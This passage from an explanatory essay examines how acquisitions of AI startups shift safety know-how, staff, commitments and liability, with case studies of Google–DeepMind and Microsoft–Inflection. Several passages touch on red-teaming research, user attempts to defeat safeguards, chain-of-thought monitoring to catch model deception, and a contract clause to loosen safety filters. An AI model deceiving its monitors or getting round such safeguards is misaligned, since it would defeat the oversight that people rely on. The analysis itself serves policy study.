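# How acquisitions of AI startups move safety know-how, teams and liability between jurisdictions

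## What changes hands when an AI startup is bought, and who can review the deal

Large technology firms absorb many AI startups, sometimes across national borders. The buyer usually wants the technology and the people who made it. But a startup also has a safety record: tests its staff wrote to catch dangerous behaviour, logs of what went wrong with real users, public promises about what it would and would not release, and perhaps a lawsuit from somebody its product harmed. These things may go to the buyer, stay with the old company, or lapse. The legal form of the deal strongly affects which of these happens and which governments can review the deal.

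### Three forms of deal

In *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a company as essentially its assets, its people and its legal structure. Types of deal differ in which of these the buyer takes.

In a share purchase the buyer acquires the company itself. Nothing inside the company has to move on closing day. The same legal person still owns the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone holding a copy can run), still employs the staff and still owes what it owed. Only its owner is new. A buyer of a whole company gets the brand and reputation but must also shoulder the debts and liabilities, as IndustryWeek's *Practical Advice on Successor Liability* (2013) warns manufacturers. (Strictly, the debts remain in the acquired company, and the buyer feels them because it now owns that company.)

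In an asset purchase, the buyer takes only the code, weights or patents that the parties have listed. The company and everything not on the list stay with its owners. *Avoiding Successor Liability in Asset Acquisitions*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, describes the freedom to leave unwanted liabilities behind as one advantage of an asset purchase.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm hires a startup's key staff and pays for a licence to its technology, while the startup carries on under its own name with the remaining staff. Neither the company nor, in the ordinary sense, its property changes hands. The large firm typically buys no shares or only a minority of them. Hutchinson calls this a "pracquisition", and it is also commonly called a "reverse acqui-hire". Many of the licences are non-exclusive, so the startup could in principle sell the same technology to others, though Hutchinson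 doubts that a licence is worth much without the founding engineers.

The terminology for these deals is inconsistent. In the older "acquihire", a buyer who mainly wanted the engineers still bought the whole company, so investors and the remaining staff shared in the price. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) uses "acqui-hiring" for the newer arrangement, in which nobody buys the company.

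According to Hutchinson, a buyer that mainly wants a startup's people pays for a licence mostly to placate the startup's investors. The fee lets the board present the arrangement as a genuine commercial deal, and it gives some money to investors who might otherwise have sued the directors for letting the talent leave. If that is right, the buyer may have no firm plans for the licensed model, in which case it has little reason to ask for the model's test records. The deals are also fast because the parties don't have to negotiate a merger agreement, which is where a seller would normally disclose known defects and pending claims.

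A single startup can go through two forms of deal. *The company is not the capability* (Obhan and Chimni, 2026) gives the example of the coding startup Windsurf. Google hired its chief executive and research leaders and took a licence, and days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest.

The table shows the usual position in the United States. A contract can change almost any entry, and some countries have laws that automatically transfer employment contracts to the buyer when a business is sold. The rows on evaluation results (records of tests of what a model can do and how it misbehaves), customer data and public promises are inferred from the form of each deal, and companies may well act differently.

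| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Same company, new owner | Stays with its former owners | Stays with its former owners; the buyer may take a minority stake |
| Model weights | Stay in the company, now under the buyer's control | Go to the buyer if listed | Startup keeps ownership; buyer may use them if the licence covers them |
| Evaluation results | Stay in the company, open to the buyer | Go only if listed | Stay with the startup unless the licence covers them |
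| Customer data | Stays in the company, under its existing terms | Goes if listed, and if privacy law and customer contracts allow | Stays with the startup unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Staff contracts | Continue with the same employer | Stay with the seller; the buyer makes new offers | Hired staff sign with the buyer; the others stay |
| Public safety promises | The same company remains the promisor, but a new owner can rewrite its policy | Stay with the seller; the buyer promised nothing | Stay with the startup, which may have lost the people who kept them |
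| Pending lawsuits | Continue against the company | Stay with the seller, with exceptions | Stay with the startup; a claim against the buyer needs its own legal ground |

### What the files hold and what the staff remember

Safety know-how is what a team knows about testing, restricting and monitoring its models. Some of it is stored in files, such as sets of test questions, incident logs and written policies on what the model must refuse. A lawyer can list these files, and an engineer can copy them in an afternoon.

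Another part exists only in people's heads. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge inside organisations, gives workplace examples that include the reasons behind a design, an awareness of past failures and unwritten rules of thumb. People do sometimes conceal what they know deliberately, but mostly they are too busy to put it into words. Someone on a safety team might remember that a colleague loosened a filter because it kept blocking people who asked about their own medication, and that the obvious replacement had already failed.

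*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 paper from the think tank RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines the related problem of how an AI developer could stop rivals from stealing its techniques. It draws on a workshop and follow-up engagements with 20 experts. A developer can keep model weights on a few secured servers, but techniques are much harder to contain because the same training recipe may exist in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads. The difficulty also depends on the technique's size. A tuning trick may fit into a few spoken sentences, whereas a bespoke training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorise.

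They write about theft, mostly of methods that make models more capable. But capability and safety methods are hard to separate. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. They credit this method with improving both usability and alignment (how well a model does what people intend).

Testing looks like the part of safety work that should travel best as files, and even there the people matter a lot. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with the test sets for this, twelve of whom had built their own and ten of whom had reused somebody else's. Twenty of them thought of the job as a search through an endless space of possible prompts. The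 other two thought of it as sorting outputs against fixed labels of harm. Those two outlooks lead to different tests and different measures of success, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that test makers rarely document such choices. So a buyer who receives the test set alone inherits somebody's judgment about what counts as harm, without the reasons and without a list of what they left out. (Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so this is indirect evidence about startups.)

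Industrial experience supports the same conclusion. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work with Microsoft's own products, reports that the human element is crucial and that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking, or scoring a model on a standard set of tests. Finding new failures takes people who are good at looking for them, whereas anyone with the files can rerun an existing benchmark.

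When those people leave, they take the unwritten part with them. The essay *tl;dr* (2024), on AI and software engineering, describes the same loss in ordinary software, where engineers often cannot recover the reasons for a design from the code. The law mostly allows this. Departing staff may keep the general knowledge, skill and experience they gained in a job, but *Total Recall*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a person can misappropriate a trade secret merely by remembering it. Courts find it hard to tell general knowledge from remembered secrets. The licence in a licence-and-hire deal therefore also lets the hired staff keep using what they remember without inviting a suit from their old employer, as far as it covers the startup's secrets.

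California, where much of the American AI industry is based, goes further in the employee's favour. California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids, with some exceptions, any contract that restrains a person from working in a lawful profession or business. California Code's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes such contracts unenforceable wherever the parties signed them, which matters when an engineer arrives from another state or country, though a foreign court need not agree. A California employer also cannot keep someone from joining a rival on the theory that they will inevitably disclose secrets there, according to CalChamber's guide for employers, *Trade Secrets*.

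A share purchase gives the buyer the startup's files, but the staff can still leave. Daniel Kim studied roughly 4,000 purchases of American high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011, comparing some 300,000 of their non-founding employees with similar people the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* reports that 33 percent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. Unlike the regular hires, the acquired workers had not chosen their new employer. The data end before AI safety teams were common, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but safety staff plausibly leave for the same reason. In a licence-and-hire deal, the people who move have agreed to do so, but the buyer picks them, so a safety tester the buyer overlooks stays with a company that has just lost its founders.

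### Who answers for harm already done

Suppose a startup's product injured someone before the deal. After a share purchase, the injured person still sues the same company. After an asset purchase, the usual American rule is that the buyer does not take on the seller's liabilities. The exceptions that make the buyer liable are called successor liability.

The Utah Supreme Court's *Tabor v. The Metal Ware Corp* (2007) is a clear illustration, with a kitchen appliance in place of a chatbot. A couple blamed a food dehydrator for the fire that destroyed their home. By then the maker had sold the product line to another company, under a contract stating that the buyer took on no product liability. The court held that Utah follows the general rule, with four exceptions. Most states recognise the same four, and they look like this when the seller is an AI startup:

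- Express or implied assumption: the purchase contract provides that the buyer will take over all claims about the startup's chatbot. Freshfields' *Leaving your troubles behind* adds that a buyer's conduct can imply the same thing even where the contract disclaims it.
- De facto merger: the startup swaps its models for the buyer's stock, its staff move across, and it dissolves at once.
- Mere continuation: the startup reorganises itself into a new company with the same owners and directors, and the new company buys the old one's models.
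- Fraud: founders who expect a large judgment sell the weights for a token price to a company they control, leaving an empty shell for the claimants.

The rule and its exceptions apply beyond defective appliances. A court ruling on Justia, an online law library, quotes an earlier decision that applies the rule to a seller's debts and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and the Wisconsin Court of Appeals has applied it to contracts. If a startup had promised a hospital in writing to test every new release, an asset buyer would not normally have to run those tests.

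States differ on some of the exceptions. Texas has abolished the de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions by statute, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*. California has added a fifth exception, described in PropertyCasualty360's *Chart Presents State-by-State Policy With Case Citations* (2016). It can make a buyer liable for the seller's old units if the buyer keeps making the same product line with no outward sign of new ownership. The Utah court refused to adopt this exception. A buyer's risk also rises when the seller has dissolved or run out of money, according to the law firm Taft's guide *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*.

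Under the *Tabor* ruling, a buyer that escapes the old liabilities can still be liable for its own failure to warn. This duty may matter more for AI than the exceptions do. It arises if the buyer services the product or has a similar profitable relationship with its users, knows or reasonably should know of a substantial danger, and can identify and reach people unaware of it, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. A buyer would learn of such dangers from incident logs and evaluation results, so taking these over makes ignorance harder to plead, as well as making the product safer to run. A cynical buyer might prefer to leave them out of the purchase, but that would offer limited protection because the duty also covers dangers the buyer reasonably should have known about.

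Licence-and-hire deals fit this law badly. A speaker quoted in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* observed that they let a buyer avoid the startup's liabilities. Some signs of a de facto merger may be present, since managers and staff move together and take up similar work. But the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck also lists continuity of ownership and the prompt dissolution of the old company, and these deals are structured so that the old company survives with its own shareholders. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the buyer, or a person it hired, did something wrong themselves.

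### Three kinds of government review

Foreign-investment review starts from the buyer's nationality. Officials assess whether foreign ownership or influence would endanger national security, and they can attach conditions to a deal, block it, or order the parties to reverse it after closing. China ordered such a reversal in 2026 after Meta bought the startup Manus. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews in the United States, and an office within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) conducts them in China.

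Export controls govern whether a particular item, piece of software or body of technical knowledge may go to a particular country or foreign person. Officials can grant, limit or refuse an export licence, and can penalise a transfer made without one. The controls can apply even when ownership doesn't change. For example, an engineer may need an export licence to explain a controlled technique to foreign colleagues. This is why the controls can cover a licence-and-hire deal that other reviews miss.

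Merger control is about competition. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquiring a company's shares or assets where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has let regulators examine large deals before they close, and they can seek to block those that fail the Clayton Act test. According to Torys, they now review most deals worth more than $133.9 million. A licence-and-hire deal can cost many times that and still need no filing, because the buyer acquires no voting shares and, as the law is usually read, no assets.

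Merger rules differ between countries, so a deal that needs no advance filing in the United States can still count as a merger in Britain. Obhan and Chimni report that the British competition authority decided Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff created a "merger situation" it could review, and then cleared the deal. According to Torys, the European Commission is encouraging member states to refer hiring deals that fall below the normal thresholds.

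None of these reviews covers whether the startup's safety practices will survive. An investment reviewer may be concerned with who can copy the weights, an export official with who learns a technique, and a competition authority with whether a rival has disappeared. Any of them might protect a safety team incidentally. Any duty to keep testing a model comes from AI statutes or the startup's own contracts. A buyer could close the testing team the week after an approved purchase without breaching any of the three regimes, unless a reviewer had made keeping the team a condition of approval.

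## Google and DeepMind: safety and ethics terms in a British sale to an American buyer

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million. Google bought the company's shares, so DeepMind remained a British company and kept its researchers, code and London office under an American owner. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, which reportedly limited what Google could later do with DeepMind's technology. Such terms have now been tested for nearly thirteen years, longer than in any other cross-border AI sale.

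No government is known to have asked for those limits. According to *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a forum post arguing for a break-up, no American, EU or British competition regulator scrutinised the sale. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which now requires buyers to notify the government of many AI acquisitions, came into force only in 2022. Any protection therefore had to come from a private contract.

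### The reported terms

The fullest account of that contract is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. One person familiar with the transaction said that senior London barristers drafted an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, to a panel called the Ethics Board, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. A second source said all three founders were on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

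The text of the agreement has never become public. The claim that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner comes from one unnamed person. That person may well be right, but nobody can check the account.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that Google bought DeepMind on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who resigned in 2026, had no part in the sale, but he quotes an interview in which a journalist told Hassabis that the 2014 contract had ruled out military use and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he didn't think so, and that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. He did not dispute the journalist's description of the contract. This is some confirmation that a bar on military use existed, but its wording is unknown, including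 whether it covered logistics as well as weapons, whether it expired, and who could complain if Google ignored it.

### The health unit

DeepMind's work with British hospitals is much better documented. In September 2015 DeepMind signed an information-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs three London hospitals. They planned to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened, and the trust handed over the records of about 1.6 million patients.

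In July 2017 the UK Information Commissioner found that the arrangement had broken data protection law, partly because patients had not been properly told about it. The finding was against the Royal Free because the trust legally decided how to use the records, and DeepMind only processed them on the trust's behalf. The commissioner made the trust sign an undertaking to improve but did not fine it. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the NHS and its rules on patient data were.

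The regulator held the hospital responsible, but a patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for damages on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had shared. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. A single claim for 1.6 million people could rely only on facts that were true of all of them, and the judges thought those facts were not enough to show a serious misuse of each person's private information.

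Suleyman, who ran the health unit, had offered two safeguards of his own, and Hodson describes what happened to both. One was an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. The other was a 2016 written assurance that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

Mike Bracken, a member of the panel, quit in December 2017 because, according to several people familiar with the episode, he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed, though DeepMind had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that it was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. The two accounts are compatible, since the panel could embarrass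 DeepMind in public but had no power to stop anything.

In November 2018 Google announced a health division of its own, and five days later news came that DeepMind's health unit would join it. Documents released under freedom of information law show that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind defended the assurance about patient data narrowly, telling Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that turning Streams into a Google service did not mean other Google products could use the data. That may be true, but Streams was about to become a Google service, and Suleyman had ruled out any association with Google services.

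The review panel ended with the move. The hospitals were in a stronger position because they had signed contracts themselves. Most agreed to new terms with Google in 2019, but one, Yeovil, declined.

### The ethics board and the talks that ended in 2021

Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders were seeking stronger protection for the whole company. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the negotiations. The options included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was then to review DeepMind's work.

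It is unclear how this board related to the one in the 2014 agreement. Neither a decision by the original Ethics Board nor an official list of its members has become public. The board may never have had anything to decide. According to Hodson's description, its authority covered AGI, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. A board with that remit could go years without making a decision while the company released powerful systems, and Google would not have breached the agreement.

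In Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes, Hassabis explains why he stopped pressing for formal safeguards. He had wanted safety arrangements that were "trustless", meaning they would hold even if Google's intentions changed, but he came to think this was very hard to do. He thought people negotiating years in advance would probably set the wrong limits, and he doubted that a governance board would make the right decision under real pressure. He decided to put the same energy into earning Google's trust, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up.

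Turner thinks this is backwards. An executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, but also has company shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the firm, and nobody outside the company can see what he argued for.

Hassabis gained a larger role in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and he took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. DeepMind had operated largely independently until then, according to the startup news site Sifted. The merger also made it less clear what the 2014 terms covered. If the ban on military use covered "DeepMind's technology", Google could argue that the ban did not apply to Gemini, the family of models that the merged laboratory builds.

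### The military bar

For some years, public commitments accompanied the private promise. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google dropped the contract and published AI principles. It said it would not pursue certain applications, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. That year DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Legg also signed it as individuals.

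On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later maintained that nothing had changed, because the principles had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that principles are meant to bind people beforehand, so that they cannot reason their way around them once the benefits look large. Turner's argument is stronger, because even if the policy had always included weighing benefits against harms, the old list ruled out some uses regardless of their benefits.

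In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google signed such a contract in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

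According to press descriptions reproduced by Turner, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner reads "should not" as non-binding. The contract also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. That clause is directly relevant to safety know-how, because the people who know how to build a filter are also best able to loosen it.

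The bar, if it was still in force, did not stop the deal. This does not prove that Google broke the 2014 contract, because the parties could have cancelled the bar years earlier, or it could have expired.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg News. A drone-swarm contest is easy to recognise as weapons work, but Google may never learn how its model is used under a contract that allows any lawful purpose on a classified network.

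With no board or contract visibly in the way, opposition came from the staff. About 250 employees petitioned Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and more than 600 signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, which Hassabis referred to two senior policy staff. Turner never received their assessment. (His essay is one side of the story, and he warns readers that they can't verify his accounts of private conversations.)

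More resignations followed in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She left over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, retells a BBC report in which another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, explained his own departure that month. Kirsch thought Google knew little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI and apparently could not veto a use. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles.

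The remaining staff in London are trying to write a new version of the promise into a labour agreement. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that they would soon vote on a union to represent about 1,200 people. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. DeepMind's position is that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on. British law gives this position some support, because a union recognised through the compulsory procedure can by default insist on negotiating only pay, hours and holidays. But a new law has helped the union by giving unions a right of entry to workplaces, and Google has since agreed to let the Prospect union recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change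 in the law*).

Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which forbids them to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause. The clause matters because outsiders depend on staff to tell them whether a company is keeping a secret promise.

### Could an outsider have enforced the terms?

Someone outside the Google and DeepMind deal probably could not enforce its safety and ethics terms unless the drafters made special provision for it. In English law a contract normally binds and benefits only the parties who sign it. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 makes an exception where the contract gives an outsider the right to enforce a term, or where the term purports to benefit that outsider and the contract identifies them by name or as a member of a class. The parties can exclude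 the second route, and commercial lawyers often do. American law similarly distinguishes people a contract is intended to benefit from people who merely happen to gain from it. A promise not to build weapons might benefit many people, but a civilian in a war zone would need to see the contract and would struggle to show that Google and DeepMind had meant to give them a right to sue.

Insiders are not much better placed. DeepMind could in principle sue Google, but Google owns DeepMind and can replace its directors. Any safety promise a buyer makes to the company it is buying has this weakness, because the buyer controls both sides after closing. A founder who had signed personally might have a real claim, and an English court can order a party to stop breaking a promise even if the breach has cost nobody money. But he would be suing his employer, and in 2019 the founders were still waiting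 for part of their money from the sale. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet, Google's parent, had pushed the date back by two years. Google and the founders could also agree to drop a term without telling anyone.

Company law helps to explain why DeepMind's leaders later asked for a different legal structure. A British company can entrench a safety rule in its constitution, but its shareholders can still remove the rule if they all agree, and DeepMind had only one shareholder. An independent body with a single share could have blocked the removal, and one with its own contractual right to inspect and sue could have enforced the terms. Publishing the terms would also have constrained Google, at least to the extent that it cared about being seen to break them. Turner's proposal relied on similar exposure. His review body could only advise, but a yearly report to all AI staff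 would disclose any decision by executives to overrule it. The voluntary commitments that governments later brokered with AI companies were at least public, but they too gave outsiders no clear right to sue.

### What lasted, and who paid for it

DeepMind's laboratory is still in London and still does safety research. One early result was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which DeepMind and OpenAI researchers published together in 2017. Google DeepMind also has a policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests models for and what precautions it takes if a model comes close to having them.

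The sale terms probably don't explain the framework, which first appeared in 2024, ten years after the sale and a year after the merger with Google Brain. It is company policy, so Google can rewrite it, as it rewrote its AI principles. Turner doubts that it can work fully in classified settings. The framework discusses catching deception by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Google's staff could not read that reasoning on a sealed military network, and he expects that the military would by default have nobody trained to do so. His worry is reasonable, though he is guessing about how the Pentagon runs Gemini.

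The terms may have done more for the laboratory's independence. Hassabis had negotiated for DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, and it more or less did so for nine years, which gave its safety researchers time to work without a product to ship. But DeepMind's bargaining power probably mattered more than the contract. Hodson observed in 2019 that Google would rather have DeepMind's researchers working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. Steinhorn describes similar leverage in 2026, with DeepMind so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years.

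A more favourable view of the sale is that it paid for research that nobody else would have funded. DeepMind's accounts partly support this view. In 2017 the company spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Hassabis had not been forced to sell. According to Hodson, he had cash in hand and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Games would probably not have covered losses on that scale, however. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised outside money for safety research without selling themselves outright, so some of this work would probably have happened anyway, later and with other people. DeepMind also spent most of its money on making AI more capable, and the amount it spent on safety is not public.

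This favourable reading is compatible with the view that the private terms failed because nobody independent could enforce them. Google kept funding safety research, which was useful to it and inexpensive relative to the rest of the budget. Keeping the ban on military use would have lost Google government business and perhaps exposed it to the treatment that Anthropic received, and the terms had no visible effect on that issue. An independent DeepMind might also have given way to a government customer, but a British company with its own board and shareholders would have made the decision.

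Hassabis now wants a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models. His proposal, discussed in the 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, is modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

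## Microsoft and Inflection: the staff left and the company that made the safety commitments stayed

Mustafa Suleyman, who had run DeepMind's health unit, left Google in 2022 and founded a new AI company, Inflection, with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion and confidant. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The hires turned out to include almost the whole team. Microsoft did not buy Inflection but made a licence-and-hire deal with it. Although both firms were American, competition officials in Britain, Germany and Brussels all examined the deal.

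### What Microsoft took and what Inflection kept

The fullest public account of the terms is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. It paid a further sum for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It also enlarged an existing credit line and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. The CMA removed the sums and the number of staff from the published version.

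MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) reports a price of $650 million. Microsoft paid at least part of this for the waiver, though the press often calls the payment a licence fee.

Microsoft also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for engineering support during a transition period. Inflection still owned its code and models, but its new staff needed help from the old staff. This is good evidence of how much of the company's know-how was in people's heads.

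Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright had not been an option. Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users and brand. Inflection therefore kept Pi and remained free to license its technology to anyone. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement, and shifted its focus from consumers to businesses. It offered its latest model, Inflection-2.5, to other companies, including through Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2024 it began to limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power, and said it would let users export their data.

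The deal seems to have split Inflection's safety know-how. The licence covered all the intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, which could well include test sets and evaluation methods, but the CMA redacted the itemised list. Microsoft said that none of the agreements transferred Pi's users or their data. If so, the records of how Pi had gone wrong in real conversations stayed with Inflection, while most of the people best able to interpret them had moved to Microsoft. The public record does not show what happened to the safety team. Microsoft told the CMA that some employees had stayed at Inflection or taken jobs elsewhere, and the safety staff may have been among them.

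Inflection also remained exposed to lawsuits over Pi. A person harmed by Pi would naturally sue Inflection first, because it still owned and ran the product. The waiver covered claims by Inflection and its shareholders about the hiring, but it could not remove the rights of Pi's users. The lawsuits over Google's later deal with Character.AI raise the issue of whether founders who leave, or the large firm that hires them, can also be held liable for such harm.

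### The promises Inflection had made

In July 2023 seven companies, including Inflection and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies did any of this. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company that stopped building models on that scale could keep most of its commitments without doing anything.

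Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (October 2023) was more specific. It described a dedicated safety team that did not answer to any product or technical team and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. The team watched for suspicious activity around the clock, and automatic "tripwire" systems alerted an on-call expert when a user seemed to be systematically trying to defeat the safeguards. Mental health professionals had helped test how the models handled difficult conversations, a risk for a chatbot sold as a confidant. Inflection also promised a technical safety paper, safety documentation with each new model, and a wider version of its trial scheme for security researchers to report flaws.

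Most of these promises needed a staffed safety team, and within five months almost all of Inflection's staff had gone. The policy had no provision for losing them, so the company could leave it unchanged and still become unable to carry it out. A buyer of the whole company would have inherited both the policy and the staff, and would have had to drop the policy deliberately.

On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies, again including both Inflection and Microsoft, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Inflection's team had left two months earlier, and the company had announced its new management the day before, so the new managers presumably chose to sign, or at least to remain on the list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

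Inflection missed that deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list still had Inflection among the signatories without a framework, although Microsoft had published one.

Inflection may have an innocent reason for not publishing a framework. In a statement on the deal, the European Commission (2024) said that Inflection had developed a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on) "until the transaction". A company that no longer trains such models has little to put in a framework about their most severe risks. But Inflection had changed its business before the Seoul summit, and if it had no models to cover, it could have published a page saying so.

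### What covered the same people at Microsoft

Suleyman and his colleagues still worked under the public commitments after changing employer, because Microsoft joined both sets too. Their new work came under Microsoft's White House commitments from the day they arrived, under its Seoul commitments two months later, and eventually under its published framework. This was a matter of luck, because the promises bind companies and not individuals. If they had joined a firm that had signed neither set, their new work would not have been covered by either.

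Judging by public documents, Microsoft may have kept its safety commitments better than Inflection did. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Microsoft was among the six highest scorers, all of which reached at least 60 percent. Inflection scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten of the other 15 companies. But the scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private. Inflection had said in its 2023 policy that it restricted access to data and code but could not reveal all its measures. The scores also combine documents from before and after the deal, so they can't show whether Inflection's practices got worse when the team left.

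Only Inflection had signed its own policy, and nothing in the published terms required Microsoft to adopt it. Under the deal, Microsoft could have given the newcomers an equally independent safety team or put them under a weaker review process. The policy was still the relevant promise for Pi's remaining users, but they had no practical way to find out who was now on call when a tripwire went off.

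### Why the CMA called the hiring a merger

The CMA can review a completed deal only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, the deal passes one of two size tests, and the CMA acts within a time limit. Microsoft argued that the first condition was not met because it had only hired some people.

Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It need not be a company, so Inflection's survival as a separate legal entity did not settle whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise. "Bare assets" do not normally count. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2015, in a case about what remained of the ferry operator SeaFrance. A firm that buys equipment or recruits workers on the market is growing by its own efforts. It acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have bought piece by piece, and if the extra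 value exists because the former owner had already been using those pieces together.

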